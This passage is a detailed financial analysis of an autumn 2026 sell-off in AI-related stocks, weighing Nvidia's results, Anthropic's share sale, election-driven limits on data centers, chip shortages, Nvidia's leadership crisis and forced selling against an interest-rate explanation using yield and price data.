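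Demand for AI was growing. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand in the same results that unsettled investors. The cloud industry's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts rose from about $2 trillion to about $2.5 trillion in the three months to mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026).

A backlog becomes revenue only if customers can pay. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated that the leading AI labs would contribute about 15% of the company's data-center revenue in 2026. The labs also rent chips from cloud companies, so if the 15% covers only direct purchases, Nvidia depends on the labs for more than 15% of that revenue.

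Debt made these doubts more pressing, because borrowers can't wait years for a return. Rennison (2026) wrote in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* that investors' concerns had built up over several weeks, starting with whether future profits would justify so much debt-funded building.

Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit and still support the stock market. He told Troise and Veiga that this didn't mean the bull market that began in October 2022 was over.

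### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude, began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, in history. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. The shares reached $115.10 that day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at about $97. On 20 November they fell 9.1% to $88.30.

Troise and Veiga compared the fall in Anthropic's shares, about 23% from their peak, with the slump in Facebook's after its 2012 IPO. But investors who had bought in Anthropic's offering were still up 6%. The share prices imply that the company was worth at least $1.5 trillion at the end of its second day of trading, so investors had hardly given up on AI labs. Its shares fell less on 20 November than those of Nvidia, AMD or Micron.

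Newly listed shares often swing sharply, so two days of trading are a poor test of confidence in AI. SpaceX, whose IPO had been the largest until then, rose nearly 50% in its first three days but was below its offering price a month later.

The sale mattered partly because it came two days after Nvidia published its results, in a week that some investors had billed as a referendum on AI, according to Rennison. Nvidia made huge profits and Anthropic's offering attracted plenty of buyers, yet AI stocks still plunged that Friday. Good news about current demand apparently did little to reassure investors who were worried about later years.

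### The midterm elections and limits on data centers

Opposition to data centers helped the Democrats win the midterm elections of 3 November. Laidley (2026) reported in *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* that they were set to take both houses of Congress and several important governorships. David Sekera, Morningstar's chief US market strategist, said investors feared that new governors would restrict building in the states where data centers were growing fastest.

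A data center needs land, water and a power connection, and state and local authorities can refuse or delay permits. Many planned sites didn't have their permits yet, and Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management told Reuters he expected getting them to be difficult.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the data-center capacity expected to be added in the US in 2028 at risk. The actual loss could be smaller, because some threatened projects may still go ahead on time. If each had an even chance of doing so, for example, the expected loss would be 15% of that year's additions.

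Even the full 30% wouldn't justify the share-price falls of 5 November if it affected only 2028. The chip maker in the earlier valuation example has profits that grow 13% a year until year ten, and its shares cost 33 times next year's profit. Its 2028 profit makes up less than 3% of its value today. If all its chips went to new US sites and it permanently lost 30% of that year's profit, its value would fall by just under 0.9%. Nvidia fell 9.3% on 5 November and AMD 17.3%.

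Investors must therefore have expected something worse than one bad year, or also have been selling for other reasons. A lasting 9% cut in Nvidia's expected profits would explain its fall that day. New state laws could cause such a cut if they limited building for many years and companies couldn't move the projects to other states or countries.

Restrictions would reduce competition for data centers that are already running, so their owners could charge higher rents. But restrictions would hurt chip makers, because most of their sales go into new capacity.

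The hyperscalers rose on 4 November while other technology shares fell in what Reuters described as a broad sell-off, which fits this distinction. By the next day investors were selling both groups, but they still sold the suppliers much more heavily.

The suppliers' shares also had a lot of earlier gains to lose. Laidley noted that even after the plunge on 5 November, Micron was up nearly 140% for the year, and the memory maker SanDisk was up more than 250% despite losing half its value in a month. Sekera expected the companies leading in AI technology to do well eventually, but he thought makers of commodity hardware, which had profited from temporary shortages, had further to fall.

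### Shortages of chips and memory

Companies in the building boom also couldn't get everything they wanted to buy. Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Rennison reported that recent company results had shown signs of supply constraints that could slow some businesses' growth.

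Chip shortages had spread beyond AI. Mentions of them on companies' earnings calls had risen 83%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg podcast and gave no period for the increase. Apple and the carmaker Stellantis were already absorbing billions of dollars in higher costs.

A shortage helps companies that sell the scarce parts only while it lasts. The same summary mentioned a forecast that the price of DRAM, the most common type of computer memory, would peak in 2028 and halve by 2030. If a memory maker's costs stayed the same and were more than half the peak price, that drop would wipe out its profit on each chip. Its shares can therefore fall even while it reports record profits, because investors are already considering what it might earn in 2030.

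A shortage raises a data center's costs and delays its opening. Delays are expensive because the owner has already spent much of the money, and higher interest rates make them a little more expensive.

### The leadership crisis at Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 12 November that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Kress became interim chief executive. The resignation followed reports of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* (2026) reported that the shares fell further that day.

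News reports from the following weeks differ on who was running Nvidia because its leadership changed. The company reinstated Huang on 23 November, effective immediately, after a unanimous board vote. In early December he was still chief executive, and Kress was again only chief financial officer. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) called him the "reinstated CEO", and ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) also called him CEO.

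Huang told members of Congress on 1 December that he didn't believe the woman was a spy. He also said he had shared no secrets with her, according to 24/7 Wall St. Shareholders still faced several risks after his return. A committee of independent directors was still investigating, and *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reported a wave of other investigations. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

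By 20 November Nvidia's shares had lost more than 25% since the scandal broke. A 30% gain on 23 November recovered nearly all of that loss, since a share that falls from $100 to $75 and then gains 30% is worth $97.50. This suggests the leadership crisis accounted for much of Nvidia's fall. The crisis can't explain the wider fall in chip shares, because AMD and Micron had no scandal and lost about as much as Nvidia on 20 November.

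### The case for continued growth

Nvidia's results were the optimists' best evidence. In the quarter to 25 October, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and its net profit was $65.3 billion. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue.

Nvidia also expected this growth to continue. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). In August it had published its first year-ahead forecast, of 70% growth in fiscal 2028. That meant $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026). In November it raised the growth forecast to about 75%.

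These results don't settle the matter, because the quarter ended before the elections and reflected orders customers had placed earlier. The $130 billion forecast also implies that quarterly growth will slow from 20% to 12%, although companies often set forecasts they expect to beat.

Kress's remarks on 1 December are more useful because they came after the elections and the market's worst falls. She repeated the 75% forecast and said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in sounding confident, but it also sees its customers' orders before anyone else does.

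Nvidia's shares weren't obviously expensive compared with its current profits either. The company was worth about $5.7 trillion at its record, around the start of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Four quarters like the one that ended on 25 October would bring about $261 billion in profit, so at the record investors were paying roughly 22 times that. With a 9% discount rate, and assuming all profit eventually reaches shareholders, that price is fair if profits grow by 4.4% a year forever.

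That's fast for a company that already earns so much, but far below 75%. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both expect an excellent next year and still disagree about what the shares were worth. Pessimists argued that current profits came from a burst of building and would drop when customers had enough chips or ran out of money.

### Higher rates and slower growth in the share price

In the simplest share-price formula, which divides profit by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, higher rates and doubts about growth both lower the price, but neither makes the other's effect larger.

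The company growing at 6% in the earlier examples loses 14.3% of its value when the discount rate rises from 9% to 9.5%, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate widens from 3 points to 3.5. If growth slows to 5.5% instead, the gap widens by the same amount and the value also falls 14.3%. If both happen, the gap is 4 points and the value falls 25%.

The two separate losses add up to 28.6%, slightly more than the combined loss. An investor who saw a share lose 25% could blame half on rates and half on growth, without assuming any special interaction between them. However, the formula takes the company's future profits as given, so it leaves out the possibility that higher rates cause customers to cancel their orders.

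### Projects that can't survive both

A company should build a data center if its future earnings are worth more today than it costs. Suppose a project costs 100 and earns 27 a year for five years, after running costs. Five equal payments of E are worth

E × (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵) / r

where r is the return the company needs. At 9%, this comes to 105.0, so the project is worth building. The table shows what happens if the company needs 10%, if annual earnings fall to 26.2, or both.

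| Required return | Annual earnings | Value today | Gain or loss after the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 27 | 105.0 | +5.0 |
| 10% | 27 | 102.4 | +2.4 |
| 9% | 26.2 | 101.9 | +1.9 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 99.3 | −0.7 |

Again, the losses of value roughly add up. The higher rate lowers the project's value by 2.7, the lower earnings lower it by 3.1, and the two together lower it by 5.7. But the company can't respond to a project that is 6% less attractive by building 6% less of it. It has to decide whether to build the data center at all, and with both changes it decides not to.

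It is hard to say which change caused the cancellation, because the company would have built the data center if either rates had stayed at 9% or earnings had stayed at 27. Both the Fed and weak AI revenue can therefore be blamed for it.

Across a whole industry, a small change in rates or earnings stops some projects rather than all of them. Suppose there are 100 possible projects that each cost 100, with annual earnings spread evenly between 24 and 34. At a required return of 9%, about 83 are worth building. A rise to 10% removes about 7 of them, a 3% fall in every project's earnings removes about 8, and both together remove about 15. The combined effect in this example is therefore no larger than the sum of the two, even though some individual projects fail only when both changes happen.

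The two changes together do much more damage if many projects are only just profitable. If all 100 projects earned 27, neither change alone would stop any of them, but both together would stop all 100. Some bunching like this is plausible in a boom, because developers bid up the prices of land, chips and power until new projects are barely profitable. Neoclouds with thin margins and expensive debt probably have more such projects than hyperscalers.

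Delays can be worse than either change. If the company has spent its 100 and the project then opens a year late, its value at 9% drops from 105.0 to 96.3. With the same delay at 10%, it would be 93.0. A permit dispute or a missing transformer that holds up a finished building for a year lowers the project's value about three times as much as a one-point rise in the required return. This is one reason the election and the equipment shortages could worry lenders even if the Fed changed nothing.

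### From a cancelled project to its suppliers

Suppose the project in the table is a $10 billion data center, and the owner cancels it because of the higher rate and the lower earnings. The owner loses very little at that point and avoids a loss of about $68 million in value from building it.

The chip maker loses far more. If half of the budget was for chips, it loses $5 billion in sales. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products, so a similar company would lose about $3.75 billion in gross profit, and it would still have to pay its researchers and other staff. A small change in the customer's calculation can therefore cost a supplier a lot of profit.

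The company that makes the site's turbines, fuel cells or transformers also loses an order. The local electricity company loses a customer that might have bought power for decades, and builders lose work. Each of these firms may then reduce its spending. A chip maker with fewer orders needs less memory, for example, so the memory maker has less reason to build a new factory.

A lender's loss depends mostly on when the owner cancels the project. If the owner cancels before borrowing, the lender can put the $7 billion into something else. If the owner stops halfway through construction, the lender has a claim on an unfinished building that earns no rent. The lender may then charge its next borrower a higher credit spread, which can push another project below break-even.

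Falling share prices, like those of CoreWeave and Nebius, can also stop projects. To raise $1 billion by selling new shares, a company whose share price has halved must sell twice as many, which leaves existing shareholders owning less of the business. The company may build less instead, and its suppliers then lose the orders that investors were already worried about.

How much this lowers a chip maker's value depends on how long orders stay lower. In the example with 100 projects, the one-point rise in the required return removed about 8% of the data centers companies would have built. If that cut the profits of the chip maker in the valuation example by 8% for two years, its shares would lose only about 0.5%, because profits from those two years make up less than 6% of its value. A permanent 8% cut in profits would lower the share price by 8%. Lost orders from higher rates can therefore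 cause a large fall in suppliers' share prices only if investors expect companies to build fewer data centers for many years.

A shortage also protects suppliers for a while. If a neocloud cancels an order while other customers are waiting, the chip maker can sell the chips to one of them. Kress's statement on 1 December implies that Nvidia still had customers waiting. Cancellations are a greater risk for companies that make equipment for one site, since they can't easily resell it, and for chip makers once supply catches up with demand.

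## Do the market's moves fit the interest-rate explanation?

Treasury yields fell on 22 October, 5 November and 20 November, three days when AI stocks sold off heavily. If news that interest rates would be higher than expected had driven the selling, yields should have risen. When investors start to doubt AI profits, they usually sell shares and buy safe bonds, so yields and stocks fall together.

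On 10 November high inflation data did push yields up sharply as stocks fell. But stocks fell only slightly that day.

### How the direction of yields separates causes

The idea comes from research on Fed announcements, which can surprise investors in two ways. The Fed may set rates higher than investors expected, or it may reveal that it thinks the economy is stronger than they do. Both surprises raise interest rates, but the first should lower share prices and the second should raise them. Jarociński and Karadi used this difference to separate the two kinds of surprise in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020).

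Jarociński and Karadi studied 240 Fed announcements between 1990 and 2016. For each one, they measured the change in fed funds futures and in the S&P 500 from ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after it. On 20 March 2001, for example, the Fed cut its rate by more than investors expected, yet stocks fell within half an hour. The Fed also warned in its statement that demand could stay weak, and they think this bad news outweighed the benefit of the cut.

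Rates and stocks moved in the same direction after about a third of the announcements. This wasn't just noise, because output and prices increased after rates and stocks rose together, but declined after rates rose and stocks fell.

Their main method allows each announcement to contain both a policy surprise and economic news. They also tried a cruder method that assigns each month entirely to one or the other, based on the direction of the two moves. Its policy surprises had a correlation of 88% with those from the main method, but for economic news the correlation was only 54%. Sorting by direction therefore identifies policy surprises fairly well, but economic news less reliably.

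This method is much less reliable when applied to whole days in November 2026. Little else usually happens in the half hour around a Fed announcement, but a trading day can bring an election result, a company scandal and an oil shock. Yields can also rise while stocks fall for reasons that have little to do with the Fed, such as worries about government debt. Even for Fed announcements, two kinds of news proved too few. *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks* (Jarociński and Karadi, 2025) added a third, in which investors had misjudged how strongly the Fed responds to economic data.

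*Common shocks in stocks and bonds* (Cieslak and Pang, 2021) develops a method for separating news about monetary policy, growth and risk premiums in daily data. The comparison below is much simpler. It can show which kind of news probably dominated a day, but it can't rule out other kinds.

### Yields and stocks day by day

Yield changes are in basis points, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | Main news |
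|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | −4% | — | +5.5 | Strong jobs report after a weak Broadcom forecast |
| 22 Oct | −2.6% | −18.8 | −19.3 | Doubts about AI, tension in the Middle East, trouble in France |
| 5 Nov | −5.5% | −11.5 | −5.1 | Fear of limits on data centers |
| 6 Nov | +1.1% | +5 | — | Strong jobs report |
| 10 Nov | −0.7% | +18.9 | +12.6 | High inflation |
| 20 Nov | −5.3% | — | −11 | Day after Anthropic's debut |

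#### 10 November: a rate shock with a small fall in stocks

Bonds and homebuilders' shares both reacted strongly to the inflation report of 10 November. Expensive mortgages keep buyers away from new houses, so homebuilders' shares help show whether investors are worried about rates. In the early afternoon, Lennar was down 4.4%, D.R. Horton 3.6% and PulteGroup 3.5%, according to WGAU.

AI stocks also fell, but much of the decline had other causes. Kiplinger reported closing losses of 0.7% for the Nasdaq, 0.4% for the S&P 500 and 0.3% for the Dow. That order fits the idea that technology shares are more sensitive to interest rates. However, Nvidia fell 5.5% as its board investigated Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected spy. Anthropic also announced a price range that valued it at no more than $1.405 trillion, when many investors had expected $2 trillion.

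Nvidia's fall alone can explain most of the S&P 500's 0.4% loss. In March, Nvidia made up 7.58% of the SPDR S&P 500 ETF, a fund that tracks the index (Ehsan, 2026, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*). At that weight, its 5.5% fall would take about 0.42% off the index, roughly the entire loss. Nvidia's weight may have shrunk by November, but even at 6%, its fall would account for 0.33 of the 0.4 percentage points.

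The link between yields and stock prices also looks weak in the intraday figures. At 1:29 p.m. the S&P 500 was down 0.9% and the Nasdaq 1.4%, with the 10-year yield at 5.01%. By the close stocks had recovered about half of those losses, although the yield had fallen only to 4.99%.

A small fall roughly fits Bernanke and Kuttner's finding that a surprise rate increase of 25 basis points lowered US stocks by about 1.2%. On 10 November, the average rate increase that traders expected in December rose by 7 basis points, which would imply a fall of about 0.3%. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that the US market has a duration of about 19, which allows for a larger effect. If the whole 12.6-basis-point rise in the 10-year yield had been a lasting increase in real discount rates, stocks should have lost about 2.4%.

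On either estimate, it would have taken a large move in rates to cause the S&P 500's 4.4% fall on 5 November. The move would have had to be a policy surprise of about 92 basis points, nearly four ordinary Fed increases at once, or a lasting rise of about 23 basis points in real discount rates.

#### 5 November: yields fell, especially on short-term bonds

The 10-year yield fell on 5 November despite good new economic data. AP noted that fewer Americans had applied for unemployment benefits and that productivity had grown faster than economists expected. The jobless figures would normally push yields up. The effect of the productivity figures is less clear, because they eased worries about inflation.

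The Bank of England's rate increase that day is also unlikely to have triggered the fall. Most US stocks were still rising in the morning, after the announcement, and London's FTSE 100 lost only 0.4%.

Short-term yields fell most. The 2-year yield dropped 11.5 basis points, the 5-year 7.8, the 10-year 5.1 and the 30-year 2.0, according to Cailian Press's *美股上演“黑色星期四”* (2026). Investors may have expected weaker growth and fewer Fed rate increases, or they may have wanted a safe place to keep their money for a short time. Both explanations fit this pattern, so we can't tell them apart from these yields alone.

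Bond yields do show that rates in the distant future hardly changed. If a bond's yield is roughly the average of the rates for each year of its life, the 5.1-basis-point fall in the 10-year yield means that the rates for the first ten years fell by a total of 51 basis points. The 2-basis-point fall in the 30-year yield means a total of 60 over all thirty years. The rates for years 11 to 30, which matter most for the value of distant AI profits, therefore fell by a total of 9 basis points, or less than half a basis point each.

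At 11:43 a.m. in New York, the 10-year yield was 4.839%, the S&P 500 was down 3% and the Nasdaq was down 4%, according to the Thai news agency Infoquest's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง* (2026). By the end of the day, stocks had lost roughly another 1.5%, while the yield was almost unchanged at 4.841%. Neither new fears about rates nor a growing rush into ten-year bonds seems to explain that later fall.

#### 20 November and 22 October

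On 20 November, Treasury yields began falling many hours before US stocks opened. By about 2:20 a.m. in New York, the 2-year yield was down 5.5 basis points and the 10-year 4.4, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall as Investors Seek Safe-Haven Assets* (2026). Asian stocks were falling at the time. The 10-year yield kept falling during the day, from about 5.01% to 4.93%, and Troise and Veiga reported no inflation shock or other news that would have raised rate expectations. A survey showed that consumer sentiment had improved sharply, which makes the fall in yields slightly more surprising.

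Bonds moved even more on 22 October. The 10-year yield fell 19.3 basis points, its largest daily change since March 2023, while the Nasdaq lost 2.6%. MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) counted only 15 days in the previous decade when the yield moved at least 19 basis points.

Doubts about AI don't fully explain that bond rally. Investors were also worried about the Middle East and France, and many traders had bet on higher yields. When yields fell, some of these traders had to buy bonds to close their bets, which pushed yields down further. Still, health care and utility shares held up well that day, so the selling of stocks was concentrated in technology.

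#### The sell-off of June 2026

The Nasdaq's fall on 5 June fits the interest-rate explanation better than either of the big November falls does. Employers had added 172,000 jobs, nearly twice the forecast, and investors saw a greater chance of higher rates. The 10-year yield rose 5.5 basis points to 4.532% even though oil prices fell. The Nasdaq lost 4% and the S&P 500 lost 2.6%.

But *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026) reported that the selling had begun a day earlier, after the chip designer Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast. The rise in yields was also small. With a market duration of 19, a lasting 5.5-basis-point increase would lower stocks by about 1%, well under half of the S&P 500's loss.

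The jobs report of 6 November beat forecasts by a similar amount, and Ehsan put the odds of a December increase at 78%, up from 70%. This time the Nasdaq rose 1.09%, while the Dow, which contains fewer technology companies, fell 0.46%. If fear of the Fed had been the main driver of AI stocks, they should have fallen more than other shares. But some buyers may have wanted shares that had become much cheaper the day before, which would also explain why technology did best.

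### Longer periods

Daily moves could miss a slow effect of higher rates, so it helps to compare whole weeks as well.

| Period | Stocks | 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct to 20 Nov | S&P 500 −11.6% | Fell, by an uncertain amount |
| 5 to 13 Nov | Nasdaq about +3% | About +26 basis points, measured to early on 12 Nov |
| 13 to 20 Nov | Nasdaq −10% | About −17 basis points, measured from early on 12 Nov |
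| 20 Nov to 2 Dec | Nasdaq +9.2% | +15 basis points |

The yield for 6 October, the day of the stock record, is missing, but it was almost certainly above the 20 November yield of 4.93%. It had topped 5.30% in early October, and MarketWatch's figures imply about 5.15% on 21 October.

October as a whole looks similar. Semiconductor shares fell 15.6% that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*. Treasury yields also had their largest monthly fall of the year that month, according to *避险资金大举流入美债* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

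The rate explanation fits the week after 5 November least well, because stocks ended the week higher even though expected interest rates rose sharply. Traders raised their estimate of the chance of two Fed increases by the end of January from 11% to nearly 70%, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). The 2-year yield rose from 4.46% to 4.86%. Rate expectations rarely change this much in a week.

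Selling resumed on 12 November, when the 2-year yield jumped 13 basis points in early trading. The rate explanation predicts that AI stocks fall when yields rise, but Nvidia also announced Huang's resignation that day. The following week, AI stocks had their worst losses of the autumn while yields fell.

In early December AI stocks recovered despite news that might have raised rates. On 1 December oil prices jumped nearly 5%, US job openings reached their highest level since May 2024, and a survey showed manufacturing growing for an eleventh month. Traders still saw nearly a 90% chance of a December rate increase. Yet technology shares rose 1.66% that day while health care and consumer staples fell, according to Xinhua.

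Stocks and yields moved in the same direction in all four periods in the table. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the periods start and end at turning points in the stock market, which are easy to pick in hindsight. The rebound in yields after 20 November may also just reflect frightened investors selling the bonds they had bought.

### Differences between companies

The falls on 5 November don't fit borrowing costs as the main cause, because companies with large debts didn't lose far more than those with plenty of cash. CoreWeave, which owed nearly $50 billion, fell 9.8%, hardly more than Nvidia's 9.3%. AMD, a profitable chip designer that doesn't need loans to build data centers, fell 17.3%.

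Over a longer period, up to 5 November, the neoclouds did lose half their value or more. But Nvidia was 48% below its 6 October level by 20 November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*, and the memory maker SanDisk had halved within a month. Nvidia's scandal accounts for much of its loss, but SanDisk had no similar scandal.

Among the largest companies, losses differed most between those that sell equipment to data centers and those that buy it. The hyperscalers, which are the buyers, lost only about 2% to 2.5% during trading on 5 November. This difference fits a fear among investors that companies would build fewer data centers. But the hyperscalers could also have lost less because they have easy access to money, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of falling demand from that of expensive credit.

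Other shares that depend on interest rates provide a better check. Lennar was down 4.4% at midday on 10 November, when yields rose, and gained 1% on 20 November, when yields fell, as one would expect of a homebuilder. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 10.7% on 20 November, so the concern that led investors to sell chip shares that day evidently didn't extend to homebuilders.

General Mills' 3.7% rise on 20 November is less useful for separating causes. People keep buying cereal in bad times, so investors often move into such companies when they are nervous for any reason. The rise does suggest that investors weren't selling all shares to escape higher rates.

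The pattern was already visible in the week to 6 November, when the semiconductor index lost 12.15% and the Dow lost 0.94%. In the valuation examples, chip makers were only slightly more sensitive to rates than other businesses, so the thirteenfold difference must have come mostly from something specific to AI.

### Could higher rates have caused the falls anyway?

The most common defense of the interest-rate explanation is that rates don't need to rise on a particular day to make stocks fragile. The 10-year yield was around 5% for most of November, after touching a 24-year high in early October. AP wrote that AI stocks had swung for months because of worries that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction.

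This could well be true of companies with small profits and large debts. Like the owners in the $10 billion example, they would have less cash left to deal with other bad news.

Discounting, however, doesn't create the same fragility, because a higher discount rate lowers a share's price but also makes it less sensitive to doubts about distant growth. At a 9% discount rate, the company growing at 6% loses 14.3% of its value if expected growth slips to 5.5%. At 8%, it would lose 20%. If the level of rates caused the falls, it therefore must have done so through borrowing, or by making investors who could earn 5% safely less patient with risky shares.

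The timing also doesn't fit the interest-rate explanation well. Stocks set their record on 6 October, when yields were near their peak, and fell hardest after yields had come down.

The strongest reply is that demand for safe bonds can hide a fear of higher rates. Suppose news about the Fed raises the 10-year yield by 5 basis points and lowers stocks by 1%, while panic about AI on the same day lowers the yield by 11 basis points and stocks by 3.4%. Overall, the yield would fall by 6 basis points and stocks by 4.4%, as they did on 5 November, and an observer could wrongly conclude that rates played no part.

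Investors rushed into Treasuries that day, and trading in Treasury futures was about 40% above its recent average, according to Securities Times. But investors seeking safety have little reason to bet on the Fed's decisions, so the rush should affect hike odds less than bond yields. On about 5 November, traders saw only an 11% chance of two increases by the end of January, so the market where investors could bet most directly on the Fed showed no sign of intense fear about rate increases.

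Higher rates can also affect shares after a delay. A data-center company may not pay more interest because of September's increase until it refinances in November or the following spring, so its shares could fall on a day when yields are falling. The cost of insuring CoreWeave and Oracle debt against default kept rising until late November, which fits financing stress that builds slowly. On 20 November Dow Jones reported concern that high borrowing costs would make it harder for AI companies to keep raising money.

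But unless the length of the delay is specified, almost any fall in stocks is consistent with almost any earlier rise in rates. Under the better version of the argument, companies with debts to refinance should suffer first and most. The neoclouds' collapse supports this, but AMD's one-day fall of 17.3% doesn't, unless investors already expected its customers to run out of credit.

### Borrowed money and forced selling

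Many investors sold in the autumn because they had to. Investors who buy shares partly with borrowed money can be forced to sell when prices drop. Suppose someone owns $100 of shares, owes $60 on them, and has a lender who requires the investor's stake to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the investor's stake is $30, or a third. To get back to 40%, the investor has to sell $15 of shares, whatever they think of AI. Those sales push prices down further, which can force other investors to sell.

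Something similar happened in Asia, where wealthy investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan faced margin calls (demands from lenders for more money), according to Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff*. The Hong Kong fund Aspex had already lost 16% in October, and Goldman Sachs estimated that Asia-focused equity hedge funds lost 9.4% on average that month.

Hedge funds in the US and elsewhere had begun selling AI shares before the US elections. In five trading days in October, hedge funds sold as many AI shares as they had bought, on balance, since the start of 2025. Their sales of existing holdings were about 3.5 times as large as their new short sales of technology shares, which suggests they were mainly trying to reduce risk. On 22 October the shares most popular with hedge funds fell 4.2%, their worst day since 2011.

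Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which promise a multiple of an index's daily return, added to the selling on 5 November. A fund that promises twice the return holds $200 of exposure for every $100 of investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the exposure is worth $190 and investors have $90 left, so the fund must sell $10 to bring its exposure down to $180, twice what investors have left. A fund that promises three times the return would have to sell $30. Both have to sell near the close, after prices have fallen.

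The bank Nomura estimated that leveraged ETFs sold about $47 billion of stock before the close on 5 November, Securities Times reported. It was the second-largest amount since Nomura began tracking these sales in 2006, and most of it hit technology and AI funds. The sales equalled only about 2% of the roughly $2.5 trillion that technology shares lost in value that day. But trades set the price of every share, including those nobody sells, so $47 billion of urgent orders can push prices down sharply when there are few buyers. John Flood of Goldman Sachs told clients that buyers were scarce that day, according to Cailian Press.

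This late selling fits the intraday figures, since stocks kept falling after the 10-year yield had settled. But it can't explain the 3% the S&P 500 had already lost by late morning.

Rising volatility led to more selling. The VIX jumped 75% to 28.18 on 5 November, and some funds automatically reduce their holdings when volatility rises. Analysts told Cailian Press that other investors had sold early to get ahead of these funds. According to Goldman Sachs, trend-following funds, which buy what is rising and sell what is falling, sold about $57 billion of shares in the month to 23 November and by then were betting on further falls in US stocks.

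Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reported that hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025. Goldman and JPMorgan disagreed about how much forced selling was left. Goldman estimated from its models that trend-following funds had finished most of their US selling. JPMorgan thought hedge funds still owned more than they typically do at the bottom of a severe fall.

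Something has to start forced selling, and fear of the Fed could do so as easily as an election. Forced selling does make the size of a fall a poor guide to the importance of the news behind it. But higher interest rates do little to force sales directly. A quarter-point increase would cost the investor who owes $60 an extra 15 cents a year, while a 10% fall in prices would cost them $10.

### How strategists and reporters divided the blame

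Most market reports from November list several causes without comparing their effects, which is normal for daily news. AP's account of 5 November named expensive borrowing, fears of a bubble and the elections. On 23 November Hedgeweek cited doubts about AI spending and Nvidia's troubles, and added that expectations of higher rates had increased the uncertainty. The order of the causes in these reports isn't necessarily a ranking.

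Kiplinger made one of the firmest claims about rates, writing that rising yields weighed on technology stocks on 10 November. The claim was reasonable because yields rose and stocks fell that day, but the article didn't separate the effect of yields from that of the Nvidia and Anthropic news it also reported.

Ehsan repeated the usual rule that higher rates hurt expensive technology stocks most. The same article reported that the Nasdaq rose on 6 November as the odds of a rate increase went up. The rule may still be right, but it did not hold that day.

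Several strategists thought concerns about AI were affecting bonds more than bonds were affecting AI stocks. David Groman of Citi said on 20 November that concerns about technology and AI were driving investors into government debt and lowering yields. Dustin Reid of Mackenzie Investments had given a similar account of 22 October, blaming worries about "AI overextension". Neither tested his explanation formally, but yields did fall, which is consistent with both accounts.

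Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM gave more weight to the Fed. In October he argued that falling stocks and a weaker economy could stop the Fed from raising rates as often as investors expected. By 12 November, after the inflation report, he thought investors had become too relaxed and that the Fed might still be far from finished raising rates. Each view fits the week in which he expressed it quite well, which is a reason to distrust any single explanation of the whole autumn.

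Others blamed a shortage of cash. Securities Times reported that Goldman Sachs and Bank of America expected large sales of short-term Treasury debt to draw money out of crowded AI stocks. The Treasury planned to raise about $57 billion net on 10 and 12 November, and Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion a week later, according to Dow Jones. Investors may have sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic's, but that would explain the losses before the offering better than the much larger fall on the day after trading began.

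The economist Robin Brooks did test for a causal link, but he asked whether AI had raised yields, not whether yields had lowered AI stocks. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he treated the week of the elections as a natural experiment. If borrowing for data centers had been pushing up long-term rates, he reasoned, those rates should have dropped when investors began to expect less building. The 2-year and 10-year yields fell, but the rate investors expected on a ten-year loan starting in ten years didn't. Brooks concluded that government deficits were keeping long-term rates high.

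His result covers only one week, and AI companies kept their planned bond sales even though their shares had fallen. The result is still useful for judging the stock market, because investors' expectations for interest rates in the late 2030s and 2040s barely changed in the week when US chip stocks lost 12%. A change in those expectations therefore can't have caused the fall.

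## How the fall in stocks changed the outlook for rates

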